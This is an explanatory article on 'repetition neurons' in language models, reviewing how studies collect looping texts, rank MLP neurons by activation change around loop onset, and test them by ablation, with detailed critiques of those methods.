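# Repetition neurons in language models and the effects of ablating them

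## What repetition loops and MLP neurons are

Repetition neurons are single units inside a language model whose activation rises as the model's text begins to repeat. Researchers study them to explain repetition loops, a common fault in which a model generates the same sequence over and over. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, give an example from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The text opens with a question about what you love most about your home. It then lists the view, the location, the size and about twenty other features, nearly all as two-word questions. The last of these, "The driveway?", is repeated dozens of times.

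Gemma-2B has 294,912 MLP neurons. Researchers want to know whether a small, identifiable set of them, perhaps a few hundred, causes repetition loops, and whether switching that set off stops the loops. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, published in 2024 and 2025, of open models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters.

### How a loop feeds itself

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one token and adds it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. People use it because it makes the output reproducible, but it also makes loops far more likely. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks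 a less likely token that breaks the pattern.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured how readily greedy decoding ends in a loop. They took 16,000 human-written sentences, cut each to its first 50 characters, and had Pythia, a family of open research models, continue them. Repetition followed in 82% of cases. Their definition of a cycle is strict: from some position $T$ onward, every token equals the token $n$ places later,

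$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \geq T,$$

where $n$ is the length of the repeating phrase. People hardly ever write like this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, put consecutive repetition of whole sentences at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

Xu and colleagues also worked out why a loop is so hard to leave once it begins. The word "oranges" is usually more probable after "I love oranges . I love" than after "I love" alone, because the context already contains a copy to follow. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (books, Wikipedia, and strings of random tokens), repeated each sentence up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies almost always raised it more, until it levelled off. The effect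 appeared even in the random strings, though probabilities rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with.

That last finding explains why greedy decoding gets stuck in repetition loops. It always picks the most probable next token, so it tends to produce high-probability sentences, which are the most prone to repetition. Once the token that continues the copy is the most probable one at every step, a greedy decoder cannot leave the loop.

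Xu and colleagues used a 750-million-parameter model that they had trained only on Wikitext-103. Mahaut and Franzon found the same rise in probability in Pythia-1.4B. They produced identical loops in two ways, by letting the model start repeating itself after ordinary text and by putting two copies of the phrase in the prompt. The probabilities started much lower with the second method, and the components of the model that favoured the repeated tokens were partly different. If several mechanisms can sustain the same loop, one set of neurons may account for only some of them.

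### The neurons in an MLP block

All the models here are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each position's vector separately. An MLP neuron can therefore respond to repetition only through information that attention has already brought into that vector.

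An attention block consists of several heads, each of which weighs the earlier positions in its own way. One kind, the induction head, matters especially for repetition. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e", an induction head at the final "e" attends to the "c" that came after the first "e", which favours "c" as the next token. This copying also supports in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) show a model ten short inputs labelled "Foo" or "Bar", where "Foo" marks patterned strings such as XHXH, and have it label an eleventh. They cite earlier work in which removing induction heads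 damaged this ability, so preventing loops by disabling copying may also impair in-context learning.

In its plain form the MLP block is a sum over neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, leaving out constant terms, in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the vector coming in. Neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well $x$ matches it. The activation function $f$ turns this product into the activation $a_i$. The simplest choice of $f$ replaces negative values with zero. The neuron also has an output vector $v_i$, which is the same for every input, and $a_i$ determines how much of $v_i$ is added to the total.

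MLP neurons respond to recognisable patterns in text. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in a range of times, and another to passages about television shows, so a neuron that responds to repeating text would not be surprising. It is less obvious that a handful of neurons could steer the output, because in the same model a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that none of its neurons favoured individually.

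Many newer models use a gated block instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. As *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) notes, LLaMA uses one version (SwiGLU) and Gemma another (GeGLU). Both multiply the activation by a second number that also depends on the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, b_i \, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i), \quad b_i = x \cdot u_i.$$

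The extra vector $u_i$ is also a set of learned weights. Hiraoka and Inui define a neuron as the output of the activation function, which is $a_i$ alone. In a gated model, the neuron's effect also depends on $b_i$, which this definition leaves out. With $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 0.1$, the neuron adds only $0.2\,v_i$. With $a_i = 0.5$ and $b_i = -3$, it adds $-1.5\,v_i$, a much larger contribution in the opposite direction, even though the activation is much smaller. Setting $a_i$ to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution in either kind of block. Adding 1.0 to $a_i$ always adds one $v_i$ in a plain block, but in a gated block it adds $b_i v_i$, whose size and sign can change from one token to the next.

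The total for Gemma-2B comes from 18 layers of 16,384 neurons each. Google's report, *Gemma* (2024), gives a feed-forward size of 32,768, twice that number, apparently because it counts two projections in each MLP block. Google's *Gemma explained* lists an 18-layer Gemma model with two separate projections of 16,384 in each block, one for $a_i$ and one for $b_i$. Hiraoka and Inui give the totals for the first four models below, and Doan and colleagues give the total for the fifth. The figures per layer are these totals divided by the number of layers.

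| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3-1.8B (Japanese) | 24 | 7,168 | 172,032 |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 16,384 | 294,912 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 8,192 | 229,376 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 1,024 attention heads. Doan and colleagues take this as a reason to work with neurons, because having more parts to choose from might make an intervention more precise.

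### From activity to cause

A neuron whose activation rises whenever a model loops may be causing the next repetition. But it may also just respond to the repetition, with an output vector that barely affects the next token. It may even make the loop less likely to continue, or do work that other neurons would take over if it were removed. Recordings of activation look the same in all of these cases.

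To test whether neurons help cause repetition loops, researchers have to intervene on their activations. Ablation switches a component off during generation, here by setting its activation to zero. Amplification raises an activation above its natural value, here usually by adding 1.0. If loops become rarer under ablation and more frequent under amplification, the neurons play some causal role in them.

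A neuron can be highly active yet have little effect on a model's output, as Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) found in an earlier study of factual recall, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the neurons behind the right answer. They selected neurons in two ways: by attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much a neuron's activation contributes to the probability of a given output, and by activation alone. Both methods gave about four neurons per fact. Ablating the neurons with high attribution scores lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, while ablating the most active ones lowered it by 1.47%. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17% for the neurons with high attribution scores and lowered it by 1.27% for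 the most active ones.

The comparison slightly favored the attribution score, which estimates much the same effect that ablation then measures. Still, high activation alone predicted almost nothing. Hiraoka and Inui use the difference in each neuron's activity before and after a loop begins, which is more discriminating than raw activation, so the BERT result is a reason for caution about their method but doesn't show that it fails.

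Dai and colleagues called their units "knowledge neurons". A second forerunner, *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022), extended the idea from facts to tasks. The team treated each neuron in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as a crude classifier. They took activation above the neuron's own average as a prediction of one label (a positive review, say) and activation below it as a prediction of the other. They called the neurons with the most accurate predictions "skill neurons". Adding random noise to the activations of these neurons reduced the model's accuracy much more than adding it to those of randomly chosen neurons.

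The second half of that test is a random control: the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Studies of loops need one because ablating hundreds of neurons disturbs a model whichever neurons they are, and a disturbed model may stop looping for that reason alone. They also need some check that the model still works as a language model. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

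$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

and a value of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure at each step as if it had 20 equally likely tokens to choose from.

Two groups applied these ideas to repetition in October 2024. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to repair LLaMA2-7B's translations between English and German and between English and Chinese. With one worked example in the prompt, only 0.18% to 1.46% of the outputs contained loops, far below the 82% that Mahaut and Franzon saw in free continuation. From English to Chinese, the looping outputs scored 2.08 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while outputs without errors scored 29.47. Wang, Li and colleagues adapted the knowledge-neuron method, ranked neurons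 by attribution score, and called the ones they selected "repetition neurons".

Hiraoka and Inui, who describe their work as concurrent and independent, adopted the name but used a different method. They studied ordinary text from four models rather than translations from one, and ranked neurons by activation difference. They hypothesized that these are skill neurons for copying earlier text. In 2025, Doan and colleagues used the same ranking to study how ablating these neurons affects in-context learning. A "repetition neuron" is thus a neuron near the top of one of two rankings, which may pick out different neurons in the same model.

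## Collecting looping texts and marking where each loop begins

To compare a neuron's activity before and after a loop begins, researchers need many looping texts and the exact token where each loop starts. Finding both requires a rule for what counts as a loop. Hiraoka and Inui applied a simple rule to text that their four models had generated.

### The procedure and a worked example

For each model, the steps are:

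1. Have the model generate ten tokens at random, at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Without this step, greedy decoding would produce the same text every time.
2. Let the model continue greedily.
3. Keep the text if the same ten-token sequence occurs three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens.
4. Mark the onset, the token at which the repeated sequence begins for the second time.
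5. Discard the text if it has fewer than 50 tokens before the onset or fewer than 50 after it.
6. Go on until there are 1,000 texts.

All this took less than two hours on a single GPU. Hiraoka and Inui specify greedy decoding only for a companion set of 210-token texts without loops, but they also label the "driveway" text as greedy output. Doan and colleagues mark the start of each loop in the same way and also use 1,000 looping texts per model.

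Suppose a 12-token sentence starts to loop and its first copy begins at token 80. The first ten tokens of the sentence occupy positions 80–89, then 92–101, then 104–113. These occurrences start 12 tokens apart and span 34 tokens in total, so the text qualifies. The onset is token 92, where the second copy begins. Hiraoka and Inui then average each neuron's activation over two 30-token windows. The "normal" window runs from token 62 to token 91, and the "repetition" window runs from token 92 to token 121.

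The repetition window here contains two and a half copies of the sentence. The normal window contains 18 tokens of earlier text and the whole first copy. The first copy belongs in the normal window because nothing has repeated yet when the model writes it.

### Loops that the rule misses

If the loop has period $p$ (the number of tokens in one copy), three occurrences of a ten-token sequence stretch over $2p + 10$ tokens. They have to fit within 100, so

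$$2p + 10 \leq 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq 45.$$

A model that repeats a 60-token paragraph forever does not count as looping. Within the limit, the period also determines what the two windows contain:

| Period | Length of the three occurrences | Copies in the repetition window | First-copy tokens in the normal window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34 | 2.5 | 12 of 30 |
| 25 | 60 | 1.2 | 25 of 30 |
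| 45 | 100 | 0.67 | 30 of 30 |

The middle row is probably the most typical, since Mahaut and Franzon found that periods in the two larger Pythia models they tested cluster around a mean of 25 tokens. The limit of 45 therefore probably excludes only a minority of loops, but in a typical loop the repetition window covers little more than the second copy of the phrase. At a period of 45, the normal window holds tokens 16 to 45 of the first copy and the repetition window holds only tokens 1 to 30 of the second, so a neuron that responds to some word near the start of the phrase will seem to respond to repetition. Averaging over 1,000 texts with different phrases should cancel most of this effect, though it leaves some noise. Hiraoka and Inui acknowledge that they did not account for the length of the repeated phrase.

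The rule can also accept text that doesn't fully repeat, because it checks only ten tokens of each copy. At a period of 45, the other 35 could differ every time. For example, a list would pass as a loop if every entry contained the same ten-token phrase followed by new text of constant length.

Hiraoka and Inui's rule misses some kinds of repetition. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Google's newer Gemma 4 models and distinguished tight loops, which repeat word for word, from soft loops, in which a list keeps its form but its entries all become the same answer. When they asked the smallest model for the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The rule would reject this text because the entry number changes each time, so no ten-token sequence recurs.

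Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a detector for both kinds. It flags either a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times at the end of the output, or four consecutive lines with the same content, ignoring list markers. They had people judge 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The reviewers found repetition in 44, and the detector had flagged 36 of those. The eight it missed contained long repeated blocks that either exceeded 40 tokens or varied from copy to copy. A detector from another project, Antidoom, flagged only 26 of the 44. But on 400 outputs from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and theirs flagged 74. Loop counts from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

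### How the selection can mislead

Most of the twelve looping texts that Hiraoka and Inui print become repetitive gradually before they start to loop. One from Pythia-2.8B, apparently a comment on a recipe, reads "I also added a little more pepper", then repeats the sentence with garlic powder, onion powder, oregano and basil before repeating the basil version over and over. In a Japanese example, each heading is labelled as a continuation of the previous instalment, and the numbers count down from five to zero, after which the text can only repeat itself.

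In texts like these, the normal window is already full of repetition. A neuron that responds to the recurring sentence pattern will be active in both windows, so its activity will differ little between them and it will rank low, even if it led the model into the loop. Neurons that respond to the last step, from a repeated pattern to an exact copy, will rank higher. Lazaridis and colleagues avoided the transition by leaving out 50 tokens on either side of the start of the loop. This makes the contrast cleaner but discards the moment the loop takes hold, and they used only one looping output per model for the comparison.

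The requirement of 50 tokens before the onset removes every loop that starts early. Mahaut and Franzon's procedure allows loops that begin right after the 50-character opening, roughly a dozen tokens into the text. It is unknown how many such loops Hiraoka and Inui discarded. Because the earliest possible onset is token 51, the normal window never starts before token 21, well after the ten random tokens, so both windows contain only text that the model wrote greedily. Hiraoka and Inui's ranking therefore involves no comparison of loops with human writing or with text from outputs that did not go on to loop.

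Greedy decoding also gives an unusual sample of a model's loops. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a decoding method makes it impossible to leave a loop. A greedy decoder can be stuck even when the token that continues the loop has a probability of only 30%, as long as no other token is more probable. Top-p sampling, a common alternative, draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, leaving the loop is impossible only when the token that continues it has a probability of 90% or more.

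Chen and Wang fed repeated sentences to eleven instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests). Depending on the model, every token in half of the sentences had passed the 90% mark after 5 to 71 copies. In the example with a period of 12, the repetition window ends halfway through the fourth copy. At that point, sampling could probably still have escaped many of the loops collected with greedy decoding.

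With the developers' recommended sampling settings, loops also occur more often in structured output than in prose. Chen and Wang counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of its outputs when asked for prose and 21% when asked for structured output such as tables, lists or JSON (a data format). For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. By contrast, most of Hiraoka and Inui's printed examples are prose.

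Looping also varies with the type of model. *Repetition Neurons* covers pre-trained models, which continue whatever text they are given. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports little looping in several instruction-tuned models but severe looping in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The training data for reasoning models contains a lot of backtracking and checking, which may encourage a different kind of loop.

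A larger sample from the same procedure would reduce random error but would not fix these problems, because the texts would still be selected in the same way. Hiraoka and Inui varied the number of Gemma-2B texts from 50 to 5,000 and found the top-ranked neurons in much the same layers each time. They conclude that even a small collection yields similar neurons, although two different sets of neurons could have the same spread over layers. They later test ablation on 100 looping texts from the same procedure, so the results don't establish whether the ranking works for other loops.

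### Natural and prompted repetition

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether two identically worded loops can have different causes. They used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The 82% loop rate comes from the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model looped after 98.9% of the sentence openings and the largest after 83.1%, though Mahaut and Franzon used only 1,000 sentences for these two.

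From each loop they made a pair of prompts. The natural prompt is the human-written opening plus whatever the model wrote before the loop began. The in-context learning prompt, as they call it, is the repeated phrase written twice with nothing before it. For example, one is two copies of "iridium complexes. The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the". All of the in-context learning prompts made the model continue the loop. Since both prompts in a pair lead to the same tokens under greedy decoding, any difference inside the model must come from how it arrived at them.

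Mahaut and Franzon first compared the model's confidence in the two conditions over the first ten copies. The gap in probability was large only at the start. In prompted loops, the probability rose steeply around the second copy, nearly closing the gap. Some of the early gap may arise because a fragment that starts mid-sentence, without context, gives a model little information to predict from, whatever mechanism it uses later.

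The attention heads give better evidence. For each head in Pythia-1.4B, Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map from its output to token scores and measured how strongly the head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both natural and prompted loops. In natural loops, their support peaked only at the second copy, as if the model's own repetition then acted as a prompt to copy. Other heads were specific to one kind of loop. Head 12 of layer 8 supported natural loops and worked slightly against prompted ones, while head 2 of layer 10 supported prompted loops and did little in natural ones.

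In natural loops, nearly all heads contributed a little and none worked against the loop much. In prompted loops, most heads were close to neutral, but a few favoured a token that would end the loop, and did so more strongly with each copy. In the smallest model, the same two heads dominated both kinds of loop, so this difference may depend on model size. The method shows only which token a head's output favours. Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off, so they could not confirm that the loops depend on these heads.

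Finally, they replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. With few copies in the prompt and $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained some repetition, but often of a different phrase. With more copies, prompted loops kept the same wording even at high values of $p$, while natural loops varied more. In one prompted loop, a film title was repeated identically at $p$ values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by describing prompted loops as keeping the pattern while changing the tokens, but in both accounts the two kinds of loop respond differently to sampling.

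All the loops in Hiraoka and Inui's collection are natural in this sense, so their ranking may hold only for natural loops. Doan and colleagues apply a ranking derived from model-generated loops to in-context learning prompts, whose patterned examples are closer to the prompted condition. Wang, Li and colleagues drew their looping texts from translations, a third setting. Mahaut and Franzon examined attention heads and did not rank neurons, so it is an inference that the neurons differ too, though a plausible one, because an MLP neuron receives information about earlier text only through attention.

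Neuron rankings can differ even between loops of the same kind. In two Gemma 4 models, E4B and 31B, Lazaridis and colleagues used an attribution score to rank the neurons of one layer separately for each of six looping outputs. For outputs from the same prompt, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B. The highest-ranked neurons were somewhat more consistent. In E4B, the overlap between the top 100 was about 10%, whereas two random sets of 100 from a layer of 10,240 would share about one neuron. Hiraoka and Inui average over 1,000 texts and use a different score, so their ranking should be steadier. But an average can also hide neurons that matter a lot in a few loops and hardly at all in the rest.

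## Ranking neurons by how much their activation rises

Once each looping text has a marked onset, Hiraoka and Inui score every MLP neuron by its activation difference Δ, which is its mean activation just after the onset minus its mean activation just before it. The calculation uses only the activations near the onset as the model reads each text, so it needs no training or gradients.

### The activation difference

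Let $X$ be the set of texts, $s$ the position of the onset in text $x$, and $r$ the length of each window. Let $f_n(x, m)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ when the model has read $x$ up to and including token $m$. The means before and after the onset are

$$a_n^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{|X|\,r}\sum_{x \in X}\ \sum_{m=s-r}^{s-1} f_n(x,m), \qquad a_n^{\text{after}} = \frac{1}{|X|\,r}\sum_{x \in X}\ \sum_{m=s}^{s+r-1} f_n(x,m),$$

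and the score is

$$\Delta_n = a_n^{\text{after}} - a_n^{\text{before}}.$$

All texts count equally, so $\Delta_n$ is also the average across texts of the neuron's change in activation within each text. The main experiments use $r = 30$ and 1,000 texts, so each mean covers 30,000 activations.

Hiraoka and Inui sort the neurons by Δ and call the top $K$ repetition neurons. The choice of $K$ is arbitrary. They use the top 0.5% to count neurons per layer, which is about 1,475 neurons in Gemma-2B and 860 in LLM-jp-3-1.8B, and they vary $K$ in their interventions. Doan and colleagues, who also set $r = 30$, plot which layers contain the top 1,000 neurons (about 0.2%) in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

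Because the score keeps its sign, a neuron whose activation drops when a loop starts ranks at the bottom, however large the drop. If that neuron normally promotes new wording, the drop might let the loop form, but ablating the top-ranked neurons would not show this.

The normal window also includes the step at which the model starts repeating, because the model chooses token $s$ from its activations at token $s-1$, the last token of that window. In the earlier example with an onset at token 92, the model starts the second copy at token 91, which counts as normal. Δ therefore measures activity while the model continues a copy and excludes the step that begins it.

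### A worked example and the problem of scale

The table shows three invented neurons and four texts. Each entry under "Change" is the neuron's mean activation after the onset minus its mean activation before the onset in one text.

| Neuron | Change in each text | Mean before | Mean after | Δ | Spread of the changes | Δ ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0, −2.5, +3.5, −2.0 | 7.00 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 3.19 | 0.16 |
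| B | +0.3, +0.2, +0.4, +0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.67 |
| C | +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, 0.0 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The spread is the standard deviation across texts. Neuron A ranks first by Δ, although its activation rises in two texts and falls in the other two. Neuron B's activation triples and rises in every text, but B ranks second because all its values are small. Dividing Δ by the spread puts B first and A last.

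Using more texts could show that A's activation rises on average, but not that it rises reliably from text to text. Over 1,000 texts with the same spread, the standard error of A's score would be $3.19/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.10$, so a Δ of 0.5 would clearly differ from zero. But if the changes followed a normal distribution, A's activation would still fall at the onset in about 44% of texts.

The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. In a plain MLP block whose activation function replaces negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's input vector $k_i$ and halving its output vector $v_i$ doubles the neuron's Δ without changing the model's output. With the smoother functions in the models here, this holds only approximately, and only for large activations. Those functions never return a value below about −0.3, so a neuron can reach a Δ of 1 only if its mean activation after the onset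 is at least 0.7. Ranking by Δ is therefore partly ranking by raw activation, which worked badly in the BERT experiment by Dai and colleagues.

Dividing by the spread has its own drawback, because a neuron whose activation consistently rises from 0.001 to 0.002 would score very well even though removing it would change almost nothing. The effect of an intervention depends on how much the neuron adds to the output, which also depends on $v_i$ and, in a gated model, on $b_i$.

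Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure activation and contribution separately. They studied repetition in 23 models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. If $m$ is the whole output of an MLP block and $c_i$ is the number that multiplies $v_i$ (so $a_i$ in a plain block and $a_i b_i$ in a gated one), they define a neuron's share of the output as

$$\nu_i = \frac{(c_i v_i) \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}.$$

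Ignoring constant terms, the shares in a layer add up to 1. A negative share means that the neuron's contribution points against the layer's total output. A neuron can have high activation in loops but a share near zero, in which case it is active during the repetition but contributes little to it. However, the code that Wang, Yang and colleagues use to select neurons relies on a cruder quantity, $|c_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert / \lVert m \rVert$, which ignores direction and so does not distinguish neurons that oppose the layer's output from those that support it.

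### What the ranking shows

Hiraoka and Inui found that only a few neurons have a remarkably high Δ in all four of their models. They conclude that few neurons are active only in the repetition window and note that this fits earlier reports that most MLP neurons are inactive most of the time.

Those earlier reports also suggest that the scores may be uneven for reasons unrelated to repetition. If a few neurons have far larger activations than the rest, a few will also have far larger differences between any two windows, whether or not either contains a loop. Comparing windows from ordinary text would show how uneven the scores are without repetition, but Hiraoka and Inui report no such comparison.

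*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) used a measure that does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activation. For every neuron in ProtGPT2 and ESM3, two models that generate protein sequences, the study correlated activation with a continuous score of how repetitive the sequence was. The correlations centred on zero and no neuron stood out, so the study attributes repetition to a pattern spread over many neurons. Protein sequences differ a lot from English, so this result doesn't refute the one for Gemma-2B, but it raises the possibility that the few outliers in Δ are partly due to using a raw difference.

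Wang, Yang and colleagues found small sets of neurons with a third method. They trained a classifier to recognise repetition from neuron values, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero. The classifier kept 20 to 61 neurons per model and was 96.6% to 98.8% accurate on unseen examples. It kept 26 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, whereas Doan and colleagues consider 1,000. The penalty explains part of this difference, because when many neurons carry the same information, it tends to keep a few and drop the others. Many more neurons may therefore take part in repetition than the classifier needs to recognise it.

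Hiraoka and Inui also plot the activations of the four highest-ranked neurons in Gemma-2B token by token, averaged over the 1,000 texts. The activations are higher after the repetition starts and keep rising as it continues. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons respond to recurring tokens, and hypothesise that once the activations are strong enough, the model begins to treat copying as its task.

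The four neurons were chosen for having the largest rise in these same texts, so their average had to be higher after the onset. Their continued rise within the repetition window is more informative, because a sudden jump to a constant level would have given an equally high Δ. The continued rise also fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that each further copy makes the next one more probable.

But averaging can turn sudden jumps into a gradual slope. Suppose a neuron's activation jumps from 0 to 1 at the start of the third copy in three texts with periods of 5, 15 and 25 tokens. The jumps come 5, 15 and 25 tokens after the onset, so the average rises to one third, then two thirds, then 1. Curves for individual texts, or an average aligned by copy instead of by token, would distinguish a neuron whose activation rises with the number of copies from one that switches on once. The plot also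 covers only four of the 1,475 neurons in the top 0.5%, and the rest may behave differently.

### Tests of the settings

Hiraoka and Inui tested both settings on Gemma-2B, changing one at a time. The number of texts hardly affected which layers the top neurons were in, but in the amplification experiments, neurons ranked on more texts produced more loops. This suggests that a larger sample improves the ranking somewhat.

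The window length $r$, which ranged from 5 to 50 tokens, mattered more. The neurons' spread over layers was roughly stable from $r = 15$ upward but differed for shorter windows. The interventions worked best with neurons ranked at $r = 10$ or $r = 15$, both for suppressing loops and for starting them. Ablating large numbers of neurons became less effective with longer windows. The value of 30 used in the main experiments is therefore not the best one for Gemma-2B, and the better settings raised the largest reduction in looping texts from about 25% to 35%. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from choosing the best of several settings based on the results of these same interventions.

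Hiraoka and Inui do not explain why short windows work better. They may work better because a short repetition window mainly covers the point where the model settles into the second copy. It could also be that, because the centres of the two windows are $r$ tokens apart, the text changes less in other ways between shorter windows.

If $r$ were set to each loop's period, both windows would cover the whole phrase. For the 12-token sentence whose first copy begins at token 80, the normal window would be tokens 80 to 91 and the repetition window tokens 92 to 103. Both would contain the same twelve tokens in the same order, so a neuron that responds only to a particular word would be about equally active in both. The only differences would be that the repetition window's tokens are repeats and come later.

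### Is it repetition or position?

Doan and colleagues take a high Δ as a sign that a neuron triggers repetition. But the repetition window always comes after the normal one, so anything that changes as a text gets longer will also change between the two windows.

The activation of some neurons does depend on token position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such neurons using 2,048-token samples of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron was active there. This measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. They selected neurons with a value above 0.05. Some neurons were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text contained.

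Neurons of that extreme kind should not disturb the ranking, since Hiraoka and Inui's normal window never starts before token 21. A slow drift would matter more. If a neuron's activation follows $\alpha + \beta m$, where $m$ is the position and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, then

$$\Delta_n = \beta r,$$

wherever the onset is. An increase of just 0.01 per token gives a Δ of 0.3 when $r = 30$, as high as neuron B's in the example, without any response to repetition. It is not known how many neurons in Gemma-2B drift like this over a few dozen tokens.

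The control for this is simple. For each looping text, take a text of similar length that does not loop, mark a false onset at the same position, and calculate the score in the same way. Subtracting it gives

$$\Delta_n^{\text{loop}} - \Delta_n^{\text{no loop}},$$

in which any drift common to both kinds of text cancels. A neuron that scores 0.3 in loops and 0.3 in the control drops to zero. If the control score is 0.02, most of the rise has to do with the loop.

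Neither Hiraoka and Inui nor Doan and colleagues describe such a control for the ranking. Hiraoka and Inui could have used their 100 loop-free texts per model for this, but they used them only for the amplification experiment. Both groups compare the top neurons with randomly chosen ones when they intervene, but this tests only whether the top neurons have more effect than average ones. Neurons with large or drifting activations might well have more effect for reasons unrelated to repetition.

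Wang, Yang and colleagues come closest to providing the missing control. Their classifier has to separate the repeating passages from three other groups: passages chosen from outputs that do not loop, the remaining text of those outputs, and the remaining text of the looping outputs. They choose tokens by the same rule in both kinds of output, partly to stop the classifier from relying on differences in position or window length. A neuron that is just more active late in any text should therefore help the classifier little. Their main dataset contains about 1,370 outputs of each kind.

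However, they did not apply this comparison to Δ or check whether their neurons match those that Hiraoka and Inui's score would select. Their method has the scale problem too. The penalty applies to the classifier's weights, and a neuron with large values needs only a small weight to have the same influence as one with small values, so it is penalised less. They did not standardise the values beforehand, and they acknowledge that scale may have affected the selection.

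Even after controlling for position, looping text is much easier to predict than most other text. A neuron that responds to predictable text would activate more in a loop, and it might also activate more while the model recites the alphabet or a famous speech. Comparing loops with ordinary loop-free text would not distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to repetition, because ordinary text is harder to predict. The control would have to include text that is predictable but does not repeat.

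Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, shows how to separate explanations of this kind, though for models' behaviour rather than their neurons. Wang repeated a word many times in a prompt and measured the word's probability afterwards. Directly after the repeated block, more copies raised the probability until it levelled off. Inside a new sentence after the block, the probability peaked early and then declined as copies were added, in all 13 models. By comparing six conditions, Wang traced the decline to exact repetition and ruled out text length, general redundancy and words with related meanings. The same conditions could show which of these factors raises the activation of a supposed repetition neuron.

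### Repeated tokens and attention sinks

A neuron's activation can also rise because repeated tokens trigger a mechanism that normally does something else. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The paper investigates why models asked to repeat one word many times often stop and produce unrelated text.

Their explanation involves attention sinks. In many layers of a language model, attention heads give a disproportionate share of their attention to the first token of the text, which seems to help the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks this token. One or two MLP neurons in an early layer, which they call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector, and heads in later layers then attend to it.

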